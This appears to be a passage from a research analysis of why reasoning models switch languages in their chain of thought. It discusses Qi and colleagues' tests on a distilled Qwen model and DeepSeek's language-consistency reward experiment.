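When a model fails to reason in the language it is told to use, the language it uses instead can depend on which one was requested. Qi and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model AIME questions in 11 languages and told it which language to think in. When they asked for French, the language detector identified the reasoning as English at least 96% of the time for ten of the 11 question languages. When they asked for Japanese, it identified the reasoning as Chinese at least 77% of the time for nine of the 11.

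Token count can't explain why one request led to English and the other to Chinese, since the two languages use nearly the same number of tokens under this model's tokenizer. A changing mix of models might explain such a difference in the CORE corpus, but it can't here because all these traces come from one model. Accuracy doesn't explain it well either, because the model was consistently more accurate when it reasoned in English.

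Similarity between languages is a better explanation. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, and French shares an alphabet with English. A request for Japanese may make Chinese text more likely, especially in a model that learned to reason mainly in Chinese and English. Some of the text labeled Chinese may have been Japanese, since a detector can confuse the two in short notes with many shared characters.

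The model could still write in the requested languages. Starting each trace with a sentence in the requested language raised the share of traces in that language from 46% to 98%, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

DeepSeek tested the effect of rewarding a model for staying in one language. It trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language-consistency reward it had used for R1 and once without. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this reward is the share of words in the target language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards.

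The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the results as curves. Consistency, the share of words in the target language, stayed stable with the reward and gradually declined without it. The plot's axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so roughly 86% or more of the words were in the target language even without the reward. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, on an axis from 45% to 62.5%. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward, on an axis from 38% to 50%.

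If the model was mixing English and Chinese, the experiment shows that mixing can increase during training even when switching saves almost no tokens. But DeepSeek doesn't say which languages the model mixed or which way it switched.

The experiment can't measure any effect of token cost, because DeepSeek varied the language reward and didn't report trace lengths. It also gives little evidence that accuracy causes the mixing. If mixing had helped much with mathematics, suppressing it should have lowered the AIME score. By contrast, keeping Llama in Ukrainian lowered its GSM8K score by 7 to 9 points. The two results are compatible if leaving a language helps mainly when the model reasons poorly in it. Accuracy could then explain why a model switches out of Ukrainian, but would explain much less about switches between English and Chinese, which it handles well.
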